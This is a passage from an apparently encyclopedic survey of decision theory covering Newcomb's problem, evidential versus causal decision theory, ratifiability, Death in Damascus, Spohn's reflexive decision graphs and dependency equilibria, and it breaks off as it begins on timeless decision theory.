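Even a slight remaining correlation between choice and prediction brings the problem back. Let d be the difference that the agent's choice still makes to her probability that the box is full, given everything she knows about herself. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever 1,000,000 × d is more than 1,000, or d is above 0.001. This is equivalent to the 0.5005 threshold for the predictor's accuracy. An evidential agent will therefore take both boxes only if she has learned through introspection practically everything relevant that the predictor knew.

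Huttegger replies that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each. CDT is demanding too, because it requires beliefs about causal relationships that real people may be unable to work out. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious or articulate. He concedes that an agent might reasonably think the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. In his terms, such an agent does not act with integrity, because she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her choice. The defence fails for her, but she still has to choose, and EDT may still require her to take one box.

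In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) imagines that Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a 90 per cent reliable predictor expected her to take it alone; otherwise it is empty. EDT values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2, so it advises her to take A alone. Arntzenius thinks she should distrust this advice. Mary types her choice into a computer, and before anyone carries it out she sees what the boxes contain. By then she is not completely sure what she typed. If A is empty, she will value taking A alone at $0 and taking both at $1. If it is full, she will value them at $10 and $11. Either way she will hope that she typed "both", and she can predict this before she types anything.

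Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, a maxim he takes from Edith Piaf's song. He compares one's later self to a friend who has the same aims and starting beliefs but more information, and whose advice one should surely take. A causal agent in Mary's position follows this advice, because no information about the contents could make her prefer A alone. A one-boxer can answer that people who take the advice mostly find box A empty. Mary may sensibly prefer an expected $9 with some regret to an expected $2 without it.

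### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey gave a version of the defence that does not mention common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she knows what she has decided. She should therefore evaluate each act as she would after deciding on it. An act is *ratifiable* if it is still best given that one has decided on it. With V for expected utility in the evidential sense, a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

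V(a | decision to do a) ≥ V(b | decision to do a)

The right-hand side is the value b would have for someone who had decided on a, so the agent must be able to imagine deciding on one act and performing another, perhaps through a slip. Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts decisions with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot foresee slips.

| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
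| After deciding on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| After deciding on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, because someone who has decided to take one box would do better to take both, while someone who has decided to take both has no such reason to change her mind.

The result depends on the act providing no evidence beyond what the decision already provides. Discussing the prisoner's dilemma, Jeffrey wrote that once he knows his decision, he knows "nearly as much" about the other player's choice as he will know after acting. With Newcomb's stakes, that may not be enough, because a further difference of 0.001 in probability would make one-boxing ratifiable. Spohn notes that Jeffrey changed his mind about these problems several times.

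### Deliberation in stages

Neither Eells's basic argument nor Jeffrey's explains how an agent arrives at the beliefs and desires on which she finally acts. In 1982 Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. Let x be the agent's current probability that she will end up taking both boxes. This probability rises when taking both has the higher expected utility, falls when taking one does, and stays the same when the two are equal. Each change in x is new evidence about the prediction, so she recalculates the expected utilities and x may change again.

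An evidential agent would almost always end up taking one box if deliberation taught her only about her act and the probabilities conditional on each act stayed the same. Eells proposed that she also learns about her motives, which weakens the connection between the act and the box. Skyrms represented this by letting d shrink to zero as she becomes certain of either act, and then showed that the process can stop too early.

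If she begins undecided, the act is still strong evidence, so one box looks better and x falls. As she becomes surer of taking one box, d shrinks. When d reaches 0.001, the acts are equally good and x stops falling. This point is stable, because if x fell any further, taking both would look better and x would rise again. For illustration, suppose d is 3.92x(1 − x), which makes it 0.98 when x is 0.5. She then ends up about 99.97 per cent sure of taking one box, though in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would become certain of taking both only if she began more than about 99.97 per cent sure of it.

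Eells replied in 1984 that agents are often under pressure to decide, which would push them out of indecision and towards taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that an agent's willingness to wait is not part of her preferences between outcomes. A rule that takes this willingness into account is a new decision theory, and it is unclear why pressure to decide would favour two boxes over one.

He solves this by letting the agent keep learning about herself even when the acts are tied. In his model, the probability of a full box conditional on taking one and the probability conditional on taking both are separate variables, and they approach each other however sure she is of what she will do. She may lean towards one box at first, but as d continues to shrink, taking both becomes better, and she ends up certain that she will take both. This result holds for a wide range of models because the exact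 rate of convergence does not matter. However, the models assume that the probabilities converge, which is plausible only for an agent with a degree of self-knowledge that Lewis doubted she would have.

### Death in Damascus

A causal agent can also treat her inclinations as evidence. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference to her choice, since she prefers both boxes whatever she believes about the opaque one. It does make a difference in a problem from Gibbard and Harper (1978), which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, tells him that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew that their appointment was in Aleppo.

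Gibbard and Harper turned this into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book. The book lists a city and a time for each person, based on highly reliable predictions made weeks before, and a person dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. The man knows all this when he decides where to spend the next day.

In Khan's version, the traveller is called Tereza. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1.

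| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

Let p be her probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Under CDT,

stay: 10p

flee: 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p

and staying is better if p is above 0.45. Suppose that the book is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city she chooses. If Tereza is certain that she will stay, p is 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. If she is certain that she will flee, p is 0.99, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. Each choice gives her a reason to make the other. Neither is ratifiable, and Gibbard and Harper thought that this was the right thing to say about the case.

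An evidential agent has no such difficulty. She values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so she stays. According to *Death in Damascus*, an online article on the problem, she thinks she is doomed either way and chooses the more comfortable option. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that functional decision theory does better than both evidential and causal decision theory.

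Deliberational causal decision theory applies Skyrms's process to the causal values. Let f be Tereza's probability that she will flee. Then

p = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f

If she begins at f = 0.5, then p is 0.5. Staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so f falls. At f = 0.4, p is about 0.40. Staying is now worth about 4 and fleeing about 5, so f rises. She settles at f = 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449, where p is 0.45 and both acts are worth 4.5. Khan gives 0.474, but that figure does not follow from these payoffs and this reliability. Without the cost of travel, she would settle at exactly f = 0.5.

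Tereza will reach a stable resting point if she adjusts her probabilities continuously. If she adjusts them in large steps, she may overshoot and swing back and forth between the cities, though Armendt points out that she will still settle if the steps shrink suitably over time. With more than two options, some versions of the process may have no stable resting point.

### Acting at the resting point

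At the resting point Tereza has no reason to prefer either city, but she still has to be in one of them tomorrow. Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational agent would be in this state from the start, and that describing gradual deliberation only helps us see that the state exists. He treats acting from this state as performing a mixed act, here fleeing with probability 0.449 and staying with probability 0.551. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends James Joyce's alternative.

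Joyce requires an agent to use all the relevant information she can get for free. Her own inclinations are free information, so she should keep deliberating until she learns nothing new from them. She may then pick either city, as people do when two options are tied. Armendt thinks even this is too demanding, since deliberation takes time, which is rarely free. He holds that CDT's recommendation is right at every moment, relative to what the agent believes then. Someone who can see that further thought will end in a tie may as well pick now. All three views allow Tereza to end up in either city, but Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a choice, while Joyce and Armendt accept that she may have to live with it.

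Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem (2007) challenges this permissiveness. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing him −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would hit. But she also knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. Suppose she puts her chance of hitting at 0.8. Shooting then has an expected value of 6, so CDT recommends it. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because anyone who does it should expect to miss.

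Armendt answers that Egan has applied the advice for Mary's initial beliefs to beliefs she acquires later. Once she is inclined to shoot, she should suspect that she has the lesion. If her chance of hitting falls to 0.2, shooting is worth −6, and CDT recommends refraining. But being inclined to refrain is evidence that she does not have the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. Her deliberation settles when the chance is 0.5. Armendt suggests that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after the first step of this deliberation. That may well explain the intuition, but it will not persuade someone who has followed the deliberation to its end and still thinks Mary must not shoot.

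Arif Ahmed uses a variant of Death in Damascus to argue against CDT. For a small fee, Tereza can let a coin decide where she goes, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Before the fee, the coin is worth the average of 10p and 9 − 10p, which is 4.5 for any p. The better of the two cities is always worth at least that much, so a causal agent refuses to pay at every stage of her deliberation. An evidential agent would pay up to 4.4. If Death is as reliable as before, he finds 99 per cent of the travellers who refuse the coin and half of those who buy it.

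*Dicing with death*, a blog post about Ahmed's case, replies that deliberation ends in indecision, so something other than deliberation must break the tie. If Death cannot predict this tie-breaker either, it already serves Tereza as a free coin, and she is right to refuse the merchant's. If he can predict it, the causal theorist has to answer as she did in Newcomb's problem, that the record is evidence of who will die but not that paying for the coin would cause anyone to live. The second possibility is also a problem for Eells, whose defence requires an agent's beliefs and desires to settle what she does, which they don't do here. Tereza could know all her beliefs and desires and still learn something about where Death is from the direction in which she finds herself walking.

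### An evidential agent who deliberates

Khan assumed that self-knowledge does screen off the act and asked whether Huttegger's model would then make the two theories agree in Damascus. Tereza is now an evidential agent. Let r be her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she flees, and s her probability that he is there if she stays. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10r, so staying is better whenever r + s is more than 0.9. At the beginning r is 0.99 and s is 0.01, so their sum is 1 and she prefers to stay.

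As she learns about her motives, r and s approach each other. Khan thinks it most reasonable for them to move by equal amounts and meet at 0.5, because both began as measures of Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. Their sum then never changes, staying is better throughout, and she becomes certain that she will stay. But Huttegger's conditions also permit r to fall to 0.01 while s does not change, and then she would end up fleeing. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more wherever the two probabilities meet.

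More generally, if survival is worth a, death b, and the journey costs c, the dividing line for r + s is

(a − b − c) / (a − b)

and a costlier journey lowers it, so that Tereza needs stronger evidence against Damascus before she will leave. To match the deliberating causal agent, she would have to arrive at r = s = 0.45 at exactly the moment when her probability of fleeing was 0.449. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, had already argued that even ideal evidential and causal agents would act differently in some problems where neither act dominates. They would also hope for different things in some problems where the choice is someone else's, or where there is nothing to choose.

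## The decision as a common cause: Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Eells held that the common cause of the act and the prediction influences the act through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knew her own beliefs and desires could ignore it. Spohn suggests that the decision itself may be the common cause. If he is right, a causal decision theorist should take one box.

Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. The standard two-boxer answer to the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" is that they cannot help it if a predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn came to find this "self-pitying". A repeated version of the problem, which he described in 2003, increased his doubts. An agent who faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days and follows the usual causal reasoning will take both on the last day, and a competent predictor will leave the opaque box empty.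 Nothing she does on the ninety-ninth day can change this, so she takes both then too, and so on back to the first day. She ends up with $100,000, while someone who always took one box would have nearly $100 million.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his point is easier to see in a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device called a cerebroscope will check her brain for the intention, and the payment depends only on its reading, so she doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

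The agent would gladly be ill for a few hours for $10,000. But by noon the cerebroscope will have finished checking her intention, and drinking will only make her ill. She can foresee that she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she cannot honestly intend to, and the cerebroscope will detect any pretence.

An ordinary decision graph of the puzzle has two separate parts:

drink → illness

reading → reward

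Drinking has no effect on the reading, so not drinking is better whatever the reading is. This graph omits the intention, although the reward depends on it. Spohn therefore adds a decision node, a variable whose values are complete states of mind, consisting of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. He complains that most writers use "decision node" for the act itself, which obscures the difference between deciding and acting.

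If the agent makes up her mind only at noon, the graph with a decision node is

reading → reward

decision → drink → illness

and she will decide not to drink. If she makes up her mind before midnight, it is

reward ← reading ← decision → drink → illness

Suppose that being ill is as bad as losing $1,000, that the cerebroscope never errs, and that the agent does what she has decided to do. An early decision to drink is then worth $9,000, and an early decision not to drink is worth nothing. The reward and the illness are both effects of the decision, so a causal theorist can accept these figures. Spohn concludes that the agent should decide to drink, and the next day should empty the glass without giving the matter another thought. (Her throat may revolt. The scientist should still pay her, because she had the intention.)

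The agent would do better still if she decided to drink, earned the $10,000 and then changed her mind. Spohn replies that someone who plans to reconsider at noon has not yet decided, and the cerebroscope would detect this. He grants that people make firm decisions and later reverse them. For example, a woman may honestly promise to marry a man and two weeks later no longer want to. But the graph represents the agent's own view at the time of deciding. If she expects to decide again about the same act, she cannot regard what she is doing now as deciding.

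The agent in the toxin puzzle can also choose when to decide, and deciding early pays more. Spohn connects this choice of timing with Edward McClennen's distinction between sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best option now given that prediction, while a resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out. In Spohn's graphs, the two differ only in the position of the decision node.

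### The same graph for Newcomb's problem

The corresponding graph of Newcomb's problem is

prediction ← decision → act

with further arrows from the prediction and the act to the money. An agent who decides to take one box thereby causes the predictor to expect one box, with probability 0.99. If she always carries out her decision, deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000. These are the figures that evidential decision theory gave for the two acts. Here they are the expected *effects* of the two decisions, since intervening on the decision node changes both the prediction and the act.

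In Spohn's account, the agent believes that she is rational and acts on expected utility. She cannot think that any other theory describes her better, so she should assume that a successful predictor uses something like the same theory. The predictor could have learned it by watching her behave rationally over the years, so the account doesn't require a brain scanner.

### Removing the decision node

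Spohn also wants to show that the ordinary decision graph and the graph with a decision node can represent the same decision. If they can, the usual rule for choosing acts should give the same answer in both. To show this, he needs a precise definition of the graph with a decision node and a procedure for turning it into the ordinary graph.

A *reflexive decision graph* is a causal graph with three kinds of variables: act nodes, decision nodes and occurrence variables. Each act node has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision node, and each decision node directly causes at least one act.

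Under this definition, one decision can settle several acts and come long before them. It can also have effects other than acts, and Spohn says his whole argument "stands and falls with this possibility". The cerebroscope is a fanciful example, but he points out that people constantly reveal their intentions through their faces and gestures, and we find people eerie when only their acts reveal what they intend.

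Spohn takes the *self-knowledge condition* from Eells. It requires the agent to know what state of mind she is in when she decides. If Δ₀ is the first decision node and δ₀ is her actual state of mind, then

P(Δ₀ = δ₀) = 1

This is puzzling because the whole model is supposed to represent the agent's state of mind, yet that state is also one value of a variable in the model. Spohn answers that δ₀ is the smaller model left after removing Δ₀. The larger model adds only the agent's belief that she is in δ₀ and what follows from it, neither of which helps her work out which act is best.

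He calls the removal a *truncated reduction*. It has four steps:

1. Delete the decision node and all its arrows.
2. Draw an arrow from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects.
3. Draw an arrow from each act it caused to each of its other effects.
4. Delete every arrow that leads into those acts.

In the Newcomb graph, the decision node has no causes, so the second step adds nothing. The third step adds an arrow from the act to the prediction:

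act → prediction

The arrows to the money remain. The usual rule now recommends taking one box, because the act makes a difference to the probability of the prediction.

The new arrow runs backwards in time, but Spohn does not think that the act causes the prediction. When a variable is removed from a causal graph, an arrow between two of the remaining variables may mean that one causes the other, directly or through the missing variable, or that the missing variable caused both. Someone who had never heard of potassium deficiency would find Cheryl's bananas and her migraines correlated, and might draw an arrow from one to the other. Spohn calls the arrow from the act to the prediction a "shadow arrow", because it is only a trace of the decision that caused both.

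The self-knowledge condition would interfere with this calculation. If the agent is certain that she has decided on one box and always does what she decides, taking both boxes has probability zero, and she cannot condition on it. If she allows for slips, taking both boxes would be evidence only of a slip, not of what was predicted. Spohn therefore discards her certainty about her own state, and everything that follows from it, before he calculates the probabilities for the smaller model. This preserves his old principle that a decision model contains no probabilities for the acts under consideration.

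### Why a gene is different

The same procedure gives the usual causal advice about a gene that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. The graph is

cancer ← gene → decision → smoke

Removing the decision node adds an arrow from the gene to smoking, and the last step deletes that arrow because it leads into an act. Smoking is then independent of the gene, so an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the last step keeps the arrow from the act to the prediction because it leads out of the act. The reduction therefore removes the act's connection with the gene, which is a cause of the decision, but keeps its connection with the prediction, which is an effect of the decision.

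Spohn tests this with another version of the smoking story, in which smoking is harmless and there is no gene. Instead, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route that does not involve smoking:

cancer ← desire → smoke

Here he says that the agent should not smoke and should not even have the desire to. This agrees with the graph, since the desire is now part of the decision node and cancer is one of that node's effects.

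But it is odd to treat a desire as something the agent chooses. Suppose she has craved cigarettes for years and the craving has already done its damage. Refusing a cigarette today will not undo that damage, so she may as well smoke. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn accepts that people do not choose their desires as they choose meals from a menu, though he thinks they can influence them. His advice against smoking is therefore most convincing if the harm comes from something the agent can still settle by deliberating, such as a firm intention to smoke.

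The decision node combines beliefs, desires and an intention, and the agent doesn't control all of these equally. In Newcomb's problem, she wants the money whatever she decides. The argument for taking only one box thus requires the prediction to depend on her intention, which must still be open when she deliberates.

### The direction of the arrow

Spohn's general method for removing a common cause draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. The prediction comes before the act, so this method would draw an arrow from the prediction to the act. The last step of the truncated reduction would then delete that arrow, and the agent should take both boxes. To avoid this, Spohn stipulates that arrows between an act and the decision's other effects always start from the act, whatever their order in time. In the smaller model, the arrow therefore runs from the act to the prediction,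 and the agent should take one box.

He defends it as the only way to treat like cases alike. Suppose the cerebroscope detects the intention the agent formed before midnight but does not produce its reading until one o'clock the next afternoon, after the drinking. The general method would then draw an arrow from the drinking to the reading, and this arrow would remain. It would be strange if the agent had a reason to drink when the reading came at one o'clock but not when it came at midnight, since her decision is the only cause of the reading in both cases.

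A two-boxer can treat early and late readings alike by removing the arrow in both cases. In the full graph, forcing the agent to drink would not affect the reading, whenever it came. The arrow from drinking to the later reading remains only because someone removed the common cause before working out the effects of an intervention. This is the same mistake as concluding that Cheryl's bananas cause her migraines. Consistency between early and late readings therefore doesn't show that the arrow belongs in the model.

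Spohn's stronger reason for keeping the arrow is that the common cause is the decision the agent is making. This reason already applies in the full graph, where he thinks it intuitively clear that she should decide on one box. Keeping the arrow preserves that judgement in the smaller model but does not establish it.

The disagreement is therefore about which node the agent should evaluate. If she compares decisions, taking one box is better by $979,000. If she holds her decision fixed and compares acts, taking both is better by $1,000, as in Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. She cannot determine from the full graph which comparison to make. Spohn also has no finished rule for reflexive graphs in general. He writes of the correct rule for cases with later decision nodes, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." He thinks this does not affect the toxin puzzle or Newcomb's problem, because each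 has only one decision and one act.

### Deciding before hearing about the boxes

In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears the offer before midnight and has time to decide, but in Newcomb's problem she may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made the forecast. Spohn's account requires her to have decided before the forecast, perhaps before she had thought about the question.

Spohn suggests that deliberation often reveals a decision that a person has already made. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, so their answer was fixed before anyone asked. An agent might likewise have been committed to taking one box all along, "simply by being rational". Spohn acknowledges that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one.

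In 2003 he went further and said that the agent could choose to place her decision as early as she liked, even at the beginning of her life as a rational person, and that placing it early would be rational because it pays more. This is plausible for someone who hears the scientist's offer in the evening. But if an agent already standing in front of the boxes could choose to have decided last year, she would be influencing the past, which Spohn rules out. She can at most find out whether she had already decided. If she finds that she was always going to take both boxes, the early graph explains why the opaque box is probably empty but gives her no way to fill it.

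The comparison with polar bears is also limited because people agree about the bears only because the answer follows easily from what they know. What the agent was committed to about the boxes depends on how she reasons about such problems. Years of ordinary causal reasoning would have committed her to taking both boxes, and years of reasoning like Spohn's to taking only one. Saying that her rationality had already settled the matter assumes which way of reasoning is rational.

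In the same 2003 work, Spohn claimed only that an agent may picture her situation as the early graph does. He declined to say that she *should*, because nobody has explained how the predictor works. A hidden cause might produce both the decision and the prediction, as Eells thought. The predictor might expect the agent to decide on one box and then give in to temptation, or might have been lucky so far. In the smoking case, by contrast, the gene comes before any decision, so no graph of this kind could justify refusing to smoke.

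His caution about the predictor matters less than it seems, because so much money is at stake. Let c be the agent's confidence that her decision causes the prediction, and suppose that otherwise the two are independent. On average, deciding on one box rather than both gains her

979,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 980,000c − 1,000

which is positive if c is more than about 0.001. An agent who gives the early graph even a one in 500 chance should decide on one box, by the causal theorist's own method of averaging over causal hypotheses. Two-boxers will reply that the decision she is making now comes after the prediction, so her confidence that it caused the prediction should be zero. The size of the stakes cannot help Spohn against that reply.

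### Commitment

Critics have suspected that Spohn is describing an ordinary commitment. A participant in *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, grants that causal decision theory would recommend taking one box if people could decide in advance, but objects that the agent would then have nothing left to decide at the boxes and would behave as if under hypnotic suggestion. The participant argues that real people always decide in the present and treat their earlier intentions like advice from a close friend, which they are free to ignore.

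Others in the discussion reply that commitment is possible. A programmer can easily write a program that stores a decision and looks it up later. People often carry out plans despite how they feel at the time. They sometimes fail, but this is no special objection, since people also sometimes fail to follow every other decision theory. Another participant questions the toxin puzzle itself. The argument against drinking assumes that the agent's choice is still open at noon, but a reliable cerebroscope requires something in her brain at midnight to determine what she will do. If these assumptions cannot both be true, the puzzle is inconsistent.

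Spohn accepts the comparison with commitment. Part of deciding to do something later, he says, is intending not to reopen the question in the meantime, and people need varying amounts of willpower for this. Ulysses knew that he could not resist the Sirens by resolve alone, so he had himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage. Taking one box is not unpleasant, though the agent may still be tempted by the extra thousand dollars. Spohn claims only that her decision was the right one to make, not that she will stick to it.

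Two-boxers already accept that an agent who could make a binding resolution before the prediction should resolve to take one box. Spohn adds that when she stands in front of the boxes, she is carrying out a decision and has no new one to make. This works for an agent who simply reaches for the opaque box. But if she stops to ask whether she should take both, she is deciding again. The graph with a late decision then describes her situation, and taking both boxes gains her $1,000. Spohn can reply that someone who had properly decided would not have stopped to ask. But he gives someone who has stopped no reason to take one box, apart from the decision she is already questioning.

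### Whether the theory is still causal

Spohn says that his argument stays within causal decision theory. He denies that two-boxing could be part of that theory's definition, since Eells recommended taking both boxes and still counted as an evidential theorist. Every arrow in a reflexive graph stands for ordinary causation. Spohn also rejects evidence as a guide to action in the gene cases, and allows it to matter only when the agent's own decision is the common cause. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader hoped that this would not "turn out to be a case of changing CDT and calling the result CDT", and was reassured after eight pages. Another noted the similarity to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which also adds a node for the agent's decision process.

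The theory is clearly causal in its treatment of *decisions*, which it evaluates by their effects, but less clearly causal in its treatment of acts. Spohn considers it characteristic of causal decision theory that whatever is causally independent of an act is also probabilistically independent of it. The shadow arrow, however, makes the prediction depend probabilistically on an act that does not cause it. Spohn can say that the rule still holds formally, because the prediction now comes after the act in the graph, but he also says that the shadow arrow does not mean causation.

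The tension is greater in Spohn's later talk. He still defends causal decision theory and both of his principles about acts, though he limits the principles to the acts an agent is now considering. He also repeats that acts can be evidence only about what they cause, which, taken literally, would exclude the shadow arrow. He does not mention Newcomb's problem, and he presents reflexive decision theory mainly as a way of evaluating one's future states of mind, for example when deciding whether to cultivate a taste for good wine or to fight an addiction.

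He still considers the side effects of decisions, however. The LessWrong discussion quotes an outline of the research project on reflexive decision theory that he has led since 2020. The outline includes what he calls sensitive rationality, in which an agent takes into account that its state of mind may have effects besides the act it produces. It also includes "commissive rationality", which concerns when to commit oneself, and a new kind of equilibrium for games.

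### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) tries to show how cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma could be rational. His players are Ann and Bob, and each cell of the payoff table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. When Ann calculates whether to change her choice, she treats the probabilities of Bob's acts as the same whatever she does. Defecting always gains her 1, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn and Radzvilas with the same main title, explains that game theorists take the causal independence of the players' choices to imply that each choice is no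 evidence about the other.

Spohn drops this assumption. He begins with a joint probability distribution p over the pairs of acts. In a dependency equilibrium, every act that has positive probability must maximise the player's *conditional* expected utility. For Ann, with u for her utility, this means that

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for every act a that she might perform and every alternative a′, where the sums run over Bob's acts b. Bob's acts must meet the same condition with the roles reversed.

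For example, suppose the probability is 3/8 that both cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each of the mixed outcomes. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, and her expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, and her expected payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better for her, and the same is true for Bob, so this distribution is a dependency equilibrium.

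Certain mutual cooperation takes one more step. If Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's act given that she defects is undefined. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability and which comes ever closer to certain cooperation. The inequality has to hold for the limits of the conditional expected utilities. One suitable sequence, with ε shrinking to zero, is

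| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Ann defects | ε² | ε |

When ε is 0.01, Ann expects almost exactly 2 if she cooperates and about 1.02 if she defects. As ε shrinks, these values approach 2 and 1. The table is symmetrical, so Bob's values are the same. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player.

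The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist, so the theorist can choose one that supports cooperation. If the entry for Ann defecting while Bob cooperates were ε and the entry for both defecting were ε², Bob would almost certainly cooperate even when Ann defected. She would then expect nearly 3 from defecting, so this sequence would not support cooperation. Spohn proves that any pair of definite choices qualifies if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium also qualifies, including mutual defection. The equilibrium therefore shows that cooperating players can have consistent beliefs about each other, but gives them no reason to have those beliefs.

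Some philosophers have tried to justify cooperation with a "mirror principle", on which two people in the same decision situation will act in the same way. Ann and Bob will then either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Spohn accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. Two players who both defect also satisfy the principle, and the principle is hard to apply when the players' situations differ. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten obtained cooperation by letting the players commit beforehand, with an outside penalty for breaking the commitment, but Spohn hopes to obtain it without penalties.

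He turns instead to the players' decision nodes. In his 2003 account, Spohn draws a double arrow between them:

Ann's act ← Ann's decision ↔ Bob's decision → Bob's act

Spohn's earlier definition of a causal graph did not allow double arrows. He explains this one by supposing that each decision takes some time, so that the two can influence each other. The acts themselves remain causally independent, which he thinks is all that the prisoner's dilemma requires. He anticipates the objection that the prisoners are alone in their cells and cannot communicate. He agrees that someone who draws the graph without the double arrow will conclude that both should defect. But he thinks that fully rational players should see their decisions as entangled even without communication, because each can expect the better outcome only if they do.

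The expected benefit of being entangled does not show that they *are* entangled. In his 2007 paper, Spohn describes the players' decisions as "somehow jointly caused", which would not require any influence between the cells. But a cause behind both decisions would have the same place in the graph as the smoking gene:

Ann's act ← Ann's decision ← shared cause → Bob's decision → Bob's act

When Ann removes her own decision node, the procedure first adds an arrow from the shared cause to her act and then deletes it. Her act is now independent of Bob's, so she should defect. The same would happen to the twins in separate rooms if only their shared upbringing explained why they think alike. Spohn needs the decisions to affect each other directly, but it is not obvious how they could when the two people cannot communicate. At the end of the 2003 paper he admits to "a remaining uncertainty" and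 says that the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem seem clearer to him than the prisoner's dilemma.

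## The decision as the output of a computation: timeless decision theory

In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision causes the prediction, so the decision has to come first. An agent who hears about the boxes only after the predictor has finished must suppose that she had already decided without noticing. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2009 and 2010, does not need this supposition. In TDT, deciding is working out the answer to a question, and the answer is the same whenever someone works it out. The agent may work it out this morning, and the predictor may have worked it out last night. She should decide as if she were determining the answer for everyone who works it out, including the predictor.

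The case for the theory starts with ordinary arithmetic, where nobody is choosing anything.

### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators, far apart, are each about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has not done the multiplication, but she knows the answer is either 669186 or 669168 and thinks the two equally likely. She inspects every circuit in both machines and finds no faults. What probability should she now give to both displays showing 669186?

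The correct probability that both calculators will show 669186 is 50 per cent, because sound calculators agree: either both will show 669186 or both will show 669168. Yudkowsky points out that a graph containing only physical causes gives a different figure. Neither display affects the other, and the observer has already inspected their shared physical causes, so by the causal Markov condition the displays should now be independent. Each has an even chance of showing 669186, so the probability that both do is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.

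| | Physical causes only | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669168 | 25% | 50% |
| The displays differ | 50% | 0% |

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky contrasts such calculators with a pair of envelopes. Someone on Earth copies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and the other to Venus. A person who has not seen the letter can learn what is in the Mars envelope by opening the one on Venus, but a person who read the letter before it was sent learns nothing new by doing so. This is how a common cause should behave. The calculators behave differently, because an observer can watch the whole process of making them and still learn what one will show by looking at the other.

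She knows all the relevant physical facts but hasn't worked out one of their consequences, which she could do with pencil and paper. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty.

The Markov condition fails here only for a reasoner who has not worked out the product. A reasoner who knew everything that followed from her beliefs would be certain that both displays will show 669186, the correct product, and two events that are both certain are trivially independent. The example is therefore an objection to using a purely physical graph to represent a limited reasoner's beliefs, not to the idea that physical causes explain physical correlations. A decision theory needs to represent a limited reasoner's beliefs, because an agent who already knew everything that followed from her beliefs would know what she was going to do.

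### Computation nodes

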